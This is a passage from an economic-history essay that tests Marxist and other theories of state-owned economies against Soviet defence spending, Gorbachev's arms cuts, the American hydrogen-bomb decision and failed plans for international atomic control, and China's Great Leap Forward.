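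His verdict is a good reason not to choose a theory for its faithfulness to Marx. During the Second World War, the American writer Dwight Macdonald suggested a better approach in an article that appears in *Neither Capitalism nor Socialism*. He said the argument over whether Nazi Germany was capitalist was not just about words, because the answers led to different expectations about its weaknesses and about future revolts. The theories of the Soviet economy also lead to different expectations.

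| Theory | Main reason for high investment | If foreign rivals disappeared | What would reduce the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | Military competition | Investment and arms spending should fall | An end to rivalry between states |
| James and Dunayevskaya; Castoriadis | Conflict between managers and workers | The conflict would continue | Workers' control of production |
| Chattopadhyay | Competition among enterprises at home | Enterprises would still accumulate | An end to wage labour and to exchange between enterprises |
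| Trotsky and Mandel | Decisions by planners, and the need for defence | Planners could turn to consumption, but officials would keep their privileges | Democratic control of the plan |
| Hilferding | The aims of a few rulers | It would depend on what the rulers wanted | A democratic government |
| Pollock | Military competition and the rulers' desire for power | Living standards would rise and the dictatorship would eventually fall | Democracy in every rival state |
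| Ticktin | Waste, which creates a need for replacements | Waste would continue | Workers who had a real say in planning |
| Kornai | Managers who do not bear their losses | Managers would still ask for more | Letting enterprises fail |

Most of these writers, with Chattopadhyay the main exception, agree that nationalisation can end ordinary market competition between firms inside a country. They disagree about what replaces it, and their views are hard to test because several conditions usually change at once. A change of leader while the foreign threat stays the same is a fair test of Hilferding's view, while a truce that leaves the leaders and the budget rules in place is a better test of Cliff's.

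It also helps to look at arms spending separately from other investment. If arms orders fell when a threat eased, but ministries kept starting more factories than they could finish, Cliff would be right about arms spending and Kornai would be right about factory construction.

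## The Soviet arms burden and the attempt to leave the arms race, 1945 to 1991

After coming to power in 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev tried to withdraw from the arms race while the state still owned nearly all of industry. This came close to testing the rival theories of the Soviet economy. Judging the result requires knowing how much the race had cost, which the Soviet government hid from almost everyone.

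### How much the Soviet Union spent

In the 1970s and early 1980s, the published Soviet budget put defence spending at 17 to 18 billion roubles a year. Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, calls this a "transparent lie". The published figure for 1980 was 2.8 per cent of gross national product (GNP, a country's total output). Because output grew while the published defence budget did not, the figures implied that the defence burden was shrinking.

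Western agencies therefore made their own estimates. In *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, the former CIA analyst James Noren reports the agency's late series, which uses 1982 prices. NATO estimated the burden in a secret paper that also compared military costs in 1967. Harrison collects the rival figures for 1980, including those of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the US Defense Intelligence Agency. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy* records the quarrel of 1989, when the Soviet defence minister put the burden at 3 per cent in March and Gorbachev put it at 9 per cent in May.

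| Estimate | Year | Soviet defence burden (per cent of GNP) |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, late series | 1951 | 24 |
| CIA, late series | 1959 | 14 |
| CIA, late series | 1960–1990 | 14–16 |
| NATO | About 1967 | 9 |
| CIA, before its 1976 revision | Early 1970s | Under 8 |
| CIA, after its 1976 revision | Early 1970s | 11–13 |
| Official budget | 1980 | 2.8 |
| SIPRI | 1980 | 7.9 |
| Soviet figures released after 1989 | 1980 | 7.9 |
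| CIA | 1980 | 15.2 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 1980 | 15.5–17.3 |
| Gorbachev | 1989 | 9 |
| Committee on the Present Danger, an American pressure group | 1989 | 23–25 |

The American burden was about 14 per cent at the end of the Korean War in 1953, about 9 per cent in 1968 and under 5 per cent in the late 1970s. The CIA put it at 7 per cent for 1983, half the Soviet share. Even SIPRI's much lower estimate for 1980 gives the Soviet Union a heavier burden than the United States.

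### Why the estimates differ

According to Harrison, two former Soviet defence officials, Yuri Masliukov and Yevgeny Glubokov, said in 1999 that the government had moved the missing money, which went on weapons purchases and military research, into the budget for developing the national economy. The defence line then covered little more than the upkeep of the forces. They indicated that the aim was to influence arms negotiations, which had also been Stalin's reason for falsifying the budget in the early 1930s.

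The secrecy extended to Soviet leaders. One military source said only four men knew the true total: the general secretary, the head of government, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. Gorbachev recalled that even Politburo members could not see the figures. So most of the country's leaders knew they had to keep up with the United States but did not know how much it cost.

The CIA ignored the official Soviet budget and instead counted tanks, ships, soldiers and so on, then multiplied each number by an estimated price. In May 1976 it raised its estimate of Soviet defence spending in 1970 from 29 billion roubles to between 40 and 50 billion. Noren says about 90 per cent of the increase came from better information about prices and costs, and hardly any from newly discovered forces. The Soviet army was no larger than the agency had thought, but the economy was less efficient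 at equipping it, so doing so took more resources.

This partly explained what the CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* called the GNP paradox. Soviet output was about half of American output, and Soviet military programmes were at least as large. If American output is 100 and the armed forces cost 7, a country with an output of 50 and equal forces should have a burden of 14 per cent of its output. Yet people had believed the two countries' burdens were roughly the same.

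Dollar comparisons overstate Soviet military spending because they value conscripts at American wages, although the Soviet army paid them very little. The CIA's *Many Burdens of Defense* describes dollar cost as a worse measure of the burden than the share of output. Rouble prices understate the burden. Harrison cites an estimate that a rouble spent by the defence ministry bought three to four times as much machinery as a civilian rouble, because subsidies to the arms industry hid part of the cost.

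William Lee, who had worked for the CIA, and the economist Steven Rosefielde accused the agency of helping Moscow to understate its military effort. But Lee's own estimates for 1980 were 15 to 17 per cent of GNP, barely above the CIA's. Firth and Noren, who had both helped to produce the agency's estimates, give the full history of them in *Soviet defense spending* (1998).

Harrison also examines a photocopied Soviet report that a British economist received unsolicited in 1991 or 1992. It gives defence spending in 1980 as 165.6 billion roubles, over a quarter of GNP. But its figures are suspiciously neat: upkeep of the forces is exactly 40 per cent of the five-year total, and weapons are exactly 25 per cent. Harrison devised a test of authenticity, and the document scored 21 out of 40.

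Around 15 per cent seems the most reasonable estimate for 1980, though one as low as 8 per cent is possible. These figures all treat defence as one item among many in the economy, and none shows whether the Soviet Union could have spent less.

### Michael Kidron's permanent arms economy

Kidron, the economist in Cliff's group whom Mandel had attacked in 1969, thought heavy arms spending helped keep capitalism stable. His theory of the permanent arms economy was meant to explain the West's long boom between 1951 and 1968. Morris, a former supporter of Cliff's theory, summarises Kidron's theory in a hostile account, *The crisis of Stalinism and the theory of state capitalism*.

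Kidron began with Marx's argument that profitability tends to fall as firms invest more in machinery relative to labour, because only labour creates a surplus. Suppose a country's firms own machinery worth 80 and pay wages of 20, and their workers produce a surplus of 20. The rate of profit is then 20 on 100, or 20 per cent. If the firms spend the whole surplus on more machinery each year while the number of workers and the surplus stay the same, after five years their capital reaches 200 and the rate of profit falls to 10 per cent.

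Now suppose the state taxes away half the surplus and spends it on tanks, which add nothing to the machinery that firms use. After five years the firms' capital has grown only to 150, and the rate of profit before tax is about 13 per cent. Kidron called this a "leak" of investment and thought it slowed the fall in profits, delaying the crises that the fall would have caused.

The arms race also kept itself going without a world authority to enforce it. Once one state armed, its rival had to respond, and the rival's weapons justified the next round. This part of the theory is close to Cliff's, but it treats Washington and Moscow as equally compelled by competition.

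The main objection is that arms production is not outside the economy in the way Kidron supposed. A tank factory buys machine tools, hires workers and is run for profit, so capital builds up there as it does elsewhere. Morris says that many Marxists have rejected Kidron's claim for this reason. The tax also leaves the firms in the example with only 10 on a capital of 150, a return of less than 7 per cent.

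Another difficulty is that Japan and West Germany spent little on arms during the boom and grew faster than the United States. Harman accepted this and argued that the heavy spenders had held off the crisis for everyone at their own expense. Investment in the countries that spent less eventually lowered profits worldwide, which in his view explained the crises after 1973. This argument reconciles the theory with Japanese and West German growth, but it implies that each country would do best to leave arms spending to others.

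The claim that each bloc had to match the other is more relevant to the Soviet Union than the claim about delaying slumps, which hardly matters there because Soviet factories did not need to find customers.

### Whether Moscow reacted to Washington

If each bloc was matching the other, Soviet spending should have followed American spending, perhaps after a delay. The table compares Noren's account of Soviet spending with the American build-ups, which the Independent Institute dates to 1950–53, 1965–68 and 1978–87.

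| Years | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Build-up until 1953, then cuts | Burden falls as Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, demobilises soldiers |
| 1960s | Build-up from 1965 to 1968 | Rapid growth, with many more missiles, ships and aircraft |
| 1970–1974 | Cuts after the Vietnam build-up | Growth slows |
| 1975–1984 | Build-up from 1978 | Weapons purchases stay level; spending on research and upkeep keeps growing |
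| 1985–1987 | Last years of the build-up | Sharp increase, mainly in aircraft and missiles |
| From 1988 | Cuts | Weapons purchases fall sharply |

Soviet and American military spending moved in the same direction in the mid-1950s and for much of the 1960s. But Soviet spending continued to rise after 1968 while American spending fell, and Soviet weapons purchases stayed level for several years after the American build-up began in 1978.

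A delay in the Soviet response could explain some of this. CIA research from 1988 found that Soviet leaders tied weapons programmes to the five-year plans and used intelligence about Western plans when choosing those programmes. An American decision in 1979 might therefore not have affected Soviet factories until the mid-1980s. Noren treats the American role in the 1985–87 increase as an open question.

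Soviet weapons purchases stayed level, which is difficult to reconcile with strong outside pressure to arm. The CIA considered technical delays, shortages of energy and materials, and a decision to spend less as possible causes. One unpublished draft concluded that Soviet leaders had probably planned the slowdown. If so, they chose not to match an American build-up for several years and were not attacked. They could wait because they were still adding weapons to an enormous stock.

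Most statistical studies of arms races start from a model by the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson. In it, the yearly change in a country's arms equals a fraction of its rival's arms, minus a fraction of its own, plus a constant for its grievances. The first fraction measures how strongly the country reacts to its rival, and the second represents the cost of the weapons it already has. Researchers estimate these numbers from annual spending figures, and their results for the two superpowers vary with the years and data used.

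The Soviet data make such studies unreliable. In 1976 the CIA changed its estimate of Soviet spending by more than a third without changing its estimate of the number of weapons. Governments also react to what they believe. From 1976 to 1982 the CIA reported that Soviet defence spending was still growing by 4 to 5 per cent a year, and it did not announce until 1983 that weapons purchases had been level since about 1975. A study that uses the corrected series would test whether American leaders reacted to figures they did not have at the time.

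Looking at a single weapons programme avoids some of these problems. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars, to develop defences against nuclear missiles. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, examined official Soviet documents in a 2017 study and found that Soviet experts soon identified ways to avoid a technological race over missile defence. They concentrated on better missiles and anti-satellite weapons, which could defeat an American shield without copying it. His findings contradict the popular account that the Soviet Union ruined itself trying to keep up.

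Podvig also found that the American programme made arms control harder to negotiate and was not decisive in bringing it about. His study shows that a state under pressure may have a cheaper option than imitating its rival. But the Soviet countermeasures were still a response, so the study does not show that Moscow felt free to ignore the programme.

### Gorbachev's way out

In October 1986, shortly before he met Reagan in Reykjavik, Gorbachev told the Politburo that the Soviet Union had to compromise. Otherwise, he said, the United States would draw it into an arms race it would lose, because the Soviet Union was already at the limit of its capabilities. He was trying to persuade sceptical colleagues, so he had a reason to exaggerate. The CIA estimated that Soviet military spending was rising faster that year than before he took office.

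In December 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan signed a treaty to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many as the United States, and each side could inspect the other's bases. For this one class of weapon, the inspections addressed Bukharin's objection that each rival would suspect the other of cheating.

A year later, Gorbachev announced at the United Nations that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 soldiers and 10,000 tanks within two years, without requiring American cuts in return. By the logic of competitive compulsion this was dangerous, but Gorbachev could take the risk partly because he kept thousands of nuclear weapons, which made an invasion extremely unlikely even with fewer tanks.

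Gorbachev removed the pressure to match Western forces everywhere. Harrison says Soviet leaders changed their view of what they needed to deter an attack in order to leave more room for investment and consumption. Purchases of aircraft, tanks and space equipment fell sharply. Masliukov and Glubokov date the peak in total spending to 1988–89, somewhat later than the CIA's account suggests.

The savings did not reach consumers smoothly. Noren writes that factories were not equipped to change products so suddenly, and output fell, especially in the engineering industries that made weapons. The government issued more central orders to carry out the switch to consumer goods, which set back its attempt to free enterprises from such orders. It also cut energy investment too far, and this soon reduced domestic supplies and export earnings.

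Other mistakes had already weakened the economy. Gorbachev at first pushed investment and neglected living standards. His campaign against alcohol removed an important consumer good from the shops and a large source of revenue from the budget. World energy prices fell after 1985, and bad weather between 1984 and 1987 cost about 6 per cent of farm output. Partial reforms then weakened central control before markets could replace it, and in 1991 the republics refused to finance the Soviet budget.

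The retreat is therefore a poor test of Cliff's theory against Kornai's. Arms purchases fell when the leaders decided that the threat was smaller, as Cliff's theory predicts. But investment fell partly because the government ordered cuts and partly because the system that financed it was disintegrating, so we cannot tell whether directors in a peaceful planned economy would have kept asking for too many factories.

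The Soviet Union also lost its position as a world power. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989, and the Soviet state broke up two years later. The greater freedom that Gorbachev had allowed let people express discontent they had previously had to hide, and several republics sought independence. No foreign army caused either event. Gorbachev's fall shows that a leader can escape military rivalry with another state and still lose to opponents at home.

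### How much of the decline defence explains

If military competition destroyed the Soviet economy, it should have done so by taking resources needed for growth. Harrison works through a model by Murray Wolfson in which American spending determines the smallest army that can deter an attack. In the model, the Soviet economy must also replace worn-out machinery and pay people enough to keep them loyal. If these three needs exceed total output, the economy cannot meet them all.

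Suppose, using invented figures, that Soviet output is 100, that investment and consumption need at least 85, and that deterrence requires 12, which leaves 3 to spare. If output and these civilian needs grow by 2 per cent a year, while deterrence spending has to keep pace with American military spending growing at 3 per cent, the spare output disappears in about 23 years.

Harrison finds the model plausible at first but doubts it on closer inspection, because limits of this kind are seldom sharp. Germany, for example, tripled its war production between 1941 and 1944 while still building new industrial plant under heavy bombing. The timing is also wrong. Gorbachev relaxed the military requirement, which should have relieved the economy, but it began to collapse in 1990 anyway.

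Studies of many countries have not found a consistent link between defence spending and growth either. If a government takes money for defence from consumption, people are permanently poorer, but output can grow as fast as before. If it takes the money from investment, growth slows for a time and then recovers, because machinery is more productive where it is scarcer. By this reasoning, a steady burden should not make growth decline continuously. In the CIA's series, the Soviet burden stayed at 14 to 16 per cent for thirty years while growth kept falling.

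In a 1995 paper, the economists William Easterly and Stanley Fischer attributed most of the decline to the difficulty of replacing labour with machinery in the Soviet economy. Each additional machine therefore added less to output than in a market economy. They also found tentative evidence that defence had contributed modestly. Harrison notes that the two causes could work together, since a country that needs ever more investment to keep growing will find even a constant defence share harder and harder to bear.

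Military rivalry therefore seems to have made Soviet people considerably poorer, but not to have been the main reason their economy stopped growing. Harrison concludes that the rivalry must have mattered but that economists are still not sure how.

### What the collapse proved

Cliff's supporters celebrated the events of 1989 as confirmation of his theory. *From Stalin to Gorbachev*, Harman's (1988) postscript to Cliff's book, had already argued that reform could not cure the Soviet economy and predicted a very grave crisis. Like Cliff, Harman blamed competition with the West for excessive investment, and he added that it left workers too alienated to care about the quality of what they made.

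After the communist governments fell, Harman gave a fuller explanation. As Morris reports it, the return on each rouble of investment had been declining since the early 1950s. Meanwhile, the most productive Western companies had begun organising production across several countries, which a closed national economy could not do. Soviet-type economies could stay closed and stagnate, or open up and reveal how uncompetitive they were. Their rulers exchanged state capitalism for what Harman called multinational capitalism. He regarded this as a move "sideways" from one form of capitalism to another.

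Harman thought the ruling class had revolted against its old party and survived. As evidence, he pointed out that enterprise directors, generals and ministry officials had mostly kept their jobs in the first months.

Critics replied that this made the return of the market a surprisingly minor change. If the economy had been capitalist since 1928, selling the factories changed who owned them and how they competed, but not the kind of society they belonged to. Morris asks why a ruling class would willingly give up the form of property its power rested on. He also asks why countries such as Italy, Egypt and Chile could reduce the role of the state fairly smoothly when the Soviet bloc could not.

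The second question is stronger. Russian output fell by around two-fifths in the 1990s, which suggests that the country had to change much more than the titles of its managers. But a severe crisis does not prove that one kind of society has replaced another, since the United States remained capitalist through the Great Depression. A reasonable answer to the first question is that officials who expected to become private owners had less reason to defend state property.

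Morris also shows that Harman was no longer defending Cliff's 1948 theory. Cliff had expected stagnation only once the Soviet Union caught up with its rivals, which it never did. Harman attributed the crisis to falling returns on capital, although Cliff had denied that the law of value operated inside the country.

The continuity of personnel did not last everywhere either. Callinicos had cited the Polish interior minister, Czesław Kiszczak, who stayed in office after the communists lost power. By the time Morris wrote, Kiszczak was no longer in office and the new authorities had purged the army and his former ministry. Harman wrote in 1988 that the rulers of Eastern Europe could hardly be expected to give up state centralisation, because they had no alternative, but many of them did so within two years.

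## The American hydrogen bomb and the failed plan for international ownership

When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the American government owned its whole nuclear weapons industry, though most of the country's economy was privately owned. Within five months of the test, the government decided to develop a weapon hundreds of times more powerful. If industries expand because of private owners, the pressure to build bigger bombs should have been weak.

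### What the 1946 Act put under public ownership

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made it illegal for anyone but a new Atomic Energy Commission to own a plant for producing fissionable material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that goes into a bomb. The only exception was for research facilities too small to supply a bomb in a reasonable time. The Commission also owned all the fissionable material in the country, including any that private researchers produced, and had to compensate the previous owners. Private companies could still mine uranium, but they needed a licence to sell or move the ore. The Act also revoked patents on inventions that were useful only for weapons or for making fissionable material.

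Companies could still run the Commission's plants as contractors, subject to frequent inspections, but could not subcontract any of the work without permission. The state therefore held both the title and the decision rights, whereas the German government in the First World War had mostly taken only the decision rights.

Five civilians ran the Commission, appointed by the President with the Senate's consent. The President set the output of fissionable material at least once a year, and the Commission could make weapons only with his express consent, renewed every year. If the armed forces objected to the Commission's actions, they could appeal to him, and his decision was final. The Act thus gave one elected official the final say on what to build, but the historian Alex Wellerstein (2018) points out in *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* that it set no rules for when the weapons could be used.

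### The advice against a hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe's 2021 study of early attempts to control nuclear weapons. It also gave the hydrogen bomb project a major push, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb*. Scientists hoped to use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. Adding more deuterium would make the explosion bigger, limited only by the size of bomb that an aircraft or ship could carry.

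The Commission asked its General Advisory Committee (1949), a civilian panel under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Eight of its nine members met on 29 and 30 October, and none supported the idea. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. But only a full test could show whether a design worked, and they were not sure that a hydrogen bomb would destroy more per dollar than atomic bombs.

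Six of the eight, including Oppenheimer, said that the United States should never build a hydrogen bomb, because using one would mean deciding to kill a vast number of civilians. The Soviets might build one anyway, but the six argued that an American programme would not deter them. If the Soviets used a hydrogen bomb, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

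The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the bomb "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the United States to join other countries in pledging not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because any country that wanted a working bomb would have to test it, and the United States would very probably detect work that had reached that stage.

In the same report, the committee asked for studies of how to produce more fissionable material and for more work on battlefield atomic weapons, so it was not proposing to leave the arms race. Its members could oppose the hydrogen bomb partly because they expected the country to remain strong in atomic weapons. Oppenheimer later played down the word "never". In testimony printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he said the committee had told the Commission that its opposition could not be unqualified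 and permanent.

### The case for building it

That November, the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission sent Truman their own views in *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949). Three advised against developing the bomb at that time. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international controls, and to go ahead with the bomb if that failed and the military agreed.

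All five accepted that the Soviets knew the main ideas and could probably build the bomb about as quickly as the Americans. They also agreed that two hydrogen bomb programmes would intensify the arms race "in a new way". They disagreed about how much it would matter if only the Soviets had the weapon.

David Lilienthal, the chairman, thought hydrogen bombs would add little, because atomic bombs could already deter an attack and the extra damage to the Soviet Union would not be significant. The commissioners jointly estimated that the new bombs might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy by 1956. Henry Smyth added that a decision to refrain would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed. Dean answered that renouncing the bomb could give the Soviet Union a monopoly, might shake the confidence of allies in Western Europe and would have no good effect on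 the Kremlin.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff took Dean's argument further in *The United States Military Position* (1949). They wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the bomb if the United States did not, and that American restraint would not stop other countries. They thought the weapon might deter war and could replace a larger number of atomic bombs. The committee's main point was that the atomic stockpile would deter a Soviet Union that had hydrogen bombs, and the Joint Chiefs did not explain why it would fail to do so.

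Truman was also under pressure at home. The commissioners told him that several scientists had become "missionaries for the project" and that members of Congress had come back from the weapons laboratories eager for an immediate programme. Senator Brien McMahon planned a special meeting of the congressional committee on atomic energy. The programme was publicly owned and had no shareholders, but some scientists and politicians still wanted it to grow, and they could point to the Soviet test as a reason.

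On 31 January 1950, Truman ordered the Commission to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was technically feasible and to agree with the Department of Defense on the scale and pace of the work (Truman 1950). In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he said only that he had directed the Commission to continue its work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. He did not offer a joint pledge. In early March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books.

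### Whether Truman could have refused

Every important argument for the hydrogen bomb depended on the Soviet threat. That threat also figured in the arguments against the bomb, so it did not settle the matter alone. The law left the decision to Truman, and most of his official advisers on atomic energy had told him to wait or refuse.

The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, two years and nine months after Truman's order. Zaidi and Dafoe date the Soviet test to November 1955. If Truman had waited to detect a Soviet test and the American work had then taken just as long, the United States would have lacked a hydrogen bomb until about August 1958, nearly three years after the Soviet test. It would still have had its atomic bombs. This rough estimate assumes that the Soviets would have worked at the same speed without an American hydrogen bomb to match, which nobody can know.

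Whether such a gap was tolerable was a matter of judgement. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, a scientific article published after the committee's report became public, concluded that the committee's advice had been basically correct. Truman did not know in 1950 that he would have had so much time, although his advisers had told him the United States could probably detect a Soviet test.

The government also saw an advantage in being first. On the day of the order, Truman asked for a review of national strategy that took account of Soviet nuclear weapons. The resulting National Security Council paper, *NSC 68*, said that a Soviet lead would greatly increase the danger of an attack, while an American lead would let the United States put more pressure on the Soviet Union for a time. Yet *NSC 68* also judged that the country would be better off in the long run if nobody had atomic weapons.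 Competitive compulsion explains how the government could hold that view and still build the hydrogen bomb.

In 1950 the question was whether a hydrogen bomb could work at all. Once work had begun, American defence officials wanted more than a working bomb. In a later memorandum from State Department files, they called it "disastrous" if the Soviets were first to have about a hundred hydrogen bombs ready for delivery. In May 1952 a panel advising the State Department proposed postponing the first test, which was the last chance to stop before anyone knew for certain that the bomb could work. The United States carried out the test on schedule.

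The American decision therefore counts against the idea that competition between states requires private ownership of the industry concerned. It is consistent with Bukharin's expectation that capitalist states would arm against each other whoever ran their arms factories. But the Soviet Union, which had almost no private industry, was also developing a hydrogen bomb. The presence of a rival with the same technology explains both programmes better than either country's form of ownership does.

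### One international owner

Before this race began, the American government had proposed to give all the dangerous parts of the industry to an international body. Congress allowed for this in the 1946 Act by providing that any later treaty would override the Act.

In January 1946 the Secretary of State set up a committee under Dean Acheson and Lilienthal, and Oppenheimer led the experts who advised it. Their plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, started from the view that inspection alone would not be enough. Inspectors would have to work out what each country's uranium plants were for, whereas if only an international authority could legally run such plants, finding a national one would itself be evidence of cheating.

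The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own all uranium mines, refineries and plants that could contribute to a bomb, and do its own research, including on weapons. Countries could still run power stations, under licence and inspection, on fuel that the experts believed could not be turned into bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the experts were wrong. The United States would hand over its bombs and plants in stages, but only once the authority existed.

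The authority would have resembled Bukharin's world trust, but it would have covered a single industry and been formed by agreement. Its designers wanted to spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement broke down and each government seized whatever was on its territory. But each country would have wanted a large share of the plants, which would have given them something new to compete for. Countries would also still have had a reason to want a bomb under common ownership, although building one could have taken them longer.

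### What Baruch and the Soviets changed

The financier Bernard Baruch represented the United States on the United Nations commission that would discuss the plan. On 14 June 1946 he presented his own version, telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal five days later. At the time, only the United States had atomic bombs.

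| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | International authority owns them | International authority owns or manages them | Countries keep them and promise not to make bombs |
| Mines and refineries | International authority owns them | Private industry can run them, under licence or inspection | No international control |
| First step | Set up the authority | Survey each country's resources | Ban atomic weapons |
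| American bombs | Pass to the authority in stages | Stay in American hands during the early stages | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Cheating | Openness and cooperation | Swift punishment, possibly by atomic attack | Penalties under each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | No change proposed | Does not apply to atomic matters | Applies to all atomic matters |

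Los Alamos National Laboratory, which Oppenheimer once directed, says the original report's plan depended on Soviet cooperation. Baruch wanted a plan that could still work if the Soviet Union cheated. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that he also wanted to protect private business and to be more than a messenger for other people's ideas.

### Why the plans failed

The main difficulty was the order of the steps. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would first reveal its uranium deposits and facilities, while the United States kept its bombs. If the Americans then withdrew, they would have lost almost nothing, but the Soviets could not take back what they had revealed. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Gromyko's plan put the risk on the United States, which would destroy its bombs almost at once, with no international owner to stop the Soviets from secretly building their own.

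Smaller steps might have reduced these risks. In November 1945, Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, proposed first exchanging scientific information, then gradually opening facilities to inspection, and finally giving up the bombs. A State Department version the next month allowed a new stage to begin before the previous one was complete. But even under Bush's plan, the Soviets would have had to open their programme while the United States still had its weapons.

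Baruch spent much of his effort attacking the veto, which allowed the United States, the Soviet Union and the other permanent members to block Security Council decisions. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value, because the only real punishment for a great power would have been a threat of war, with or without a vote. The Soviets still had a reason to keep it, because they could expect to lose most votes. When the commission voted on the Baruch Plan in December 1946, ten countries supported it and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

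The American lead also made agreement harder, as Bukharin's argument about unequal rivals would suggest. In 1946 only the Americans had bombs, but the Soviets were working on their own and had little reason to accept an arrangement that would stop them before they had finished. Bush and the chemist James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet test came four years after the bombing of Hiroshima, and Smyth told Truman that it had made the Baruch Plan "outmoded".

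By the middle of 1946 neither government was trying very hard to reach an agreement. The American administration had given up hope of one and was negotiating for propaganda. The Soviets also wanted good publicity, along with information about the American programme. Both countries kept developing bombs throughout the talks. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more than enough causes, so a better order of steps might not have saved the plan. They also warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. But the Acheson-Lilienthal report does seem to have been a sincere proposal, and for a few months it was the basis of official policy in the only country that had the bomb.

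### Limits without a common owner

The United Nations dissolved its atomic energy commission in 1952. The blogger Signore Galilei suggests in *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) that a monopoly over a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. Governments turned to partial measures, beginning in 1957 with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was much weaker than the authority Acheson and Lilienthal had proposed. Each country kept its own weapons and accepted limits on some of them.

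It was often hard to tell whom a limit would help. In 1958 the American government's Ad Hoc Working Group on the Technical Feasibility of a Cessation of Nuclear Testing could not agree whether a halt to tests would help or hurt the United States militarily. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that year anyway, without a treaty, and the Soviets resumed in 1961. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, and both superpowers moved their tests underground.

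In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in Moscow after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). One froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years, and the other restricted defences against missiles. Each government could check much of the other's compliance with satellites, without sending inspectors to the other's territory. Fermi and Rabi had used similar reasoning when they wanted a rule whose violation outsiders could detect.

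The limit on defences removed one reason to build more missiles, since neither country had to overwhelm large missile defences. But the limit on launchers did not restrict how many warheads each missile carried. A country with 1,000 launchers could replace its single-warhead missiles with ones that carried three, going from 1,000 warheads to 3,000 without breaking the agreement. Both countries fitted multiple warheads to their missiles in the 1970s.

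In *Cold War to Code War*, the campaign group ControlAI concedes that SALT did not fully succeed in reducing arsenals but credits it with preparing the way for later treaties that did. The treaty Gorbachev signed in 1987 was the first to abolish a whole class of missiles. Until then, the agreements did more to make the competition predictable than to reduce its cost. By the CIA's estimates, the Soviet defence burden was no lower in the decade after the Moscow agreements than in the decade before.

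## China's planned economy as the threat of war rose and fell, 1958 to 1985

The Soviet state began to collapse soon after Gorbachev left the arms race, so it is hard to tell how peace affected Soviet investment. In China, the Communist Party stayed in power and the state kept most of industry while the leaders' expectations of war changed. In 1964 they began preparing for an American or Soviet attack. By 1985 China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, thought there might be no major war for a long time. If military rivalry alone drove accumulation, China should have invested a larger share of its output after 1964 and a smaller share once the fear had passed.

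### Overtaking Britain

In November 1957 Mao Zedong, the party's leader, said in Moscow that China could overtake Britain in steel output within fifteen years. Khrushchev had just said that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in the same period. In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise rapidly.

In *Mao's Third Front*, the historian Covell Meyskens connects the campaign with the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, a confrontation with Chiang Kai-shek's government on Taiwan and its American ally. He says the leaders were following Stalin's example and wanted to make China a major industrial and military power. But Mao had announced the target of overtaking Britain months before the crisis, and Britain was not threatening China. Britain makes more sense as a rival for status, since it was famous for its industry and seemed within reach. The leaders also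 hoped to create a communist society, which foreign military pressure did not require.

The budget does not suggest an immediate fear of war either. *Online Appendix to “The Political Development Cycle”* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2023) gives official figures showing that investment rose from 25 to 43 per cent of output between 1957 and 1959, while defence fell from 6.1 to 4.7 per cent. A small defence budget does not rule out a military aim, since Soviet leaders had built factories before they bought most of their weapons. But status and ideology explain the target itself better.

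By the same figures, the campaign took about 45 million workers out of farming in 1958, a fifth of the total. Farm output in 1960 was 29 per cent lower than in 1957, yet net exports of farm products had doubled and were helping to pay for industrial imports. Meyskens puts the deaths in the resulting famine at around 30 million.

Deng, Liu Shaoqi and other leaders then cut investment to 15 per cent of output by 1962, even as China's position was getting worse. Chiang's commandos were raiding the southeast, China fought a border war with India in 1962, and the Soviet Union had turned from an ally into an enemy. The famine had left the leaders little room to respond by building more steelworks.

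### Industry in the mountains

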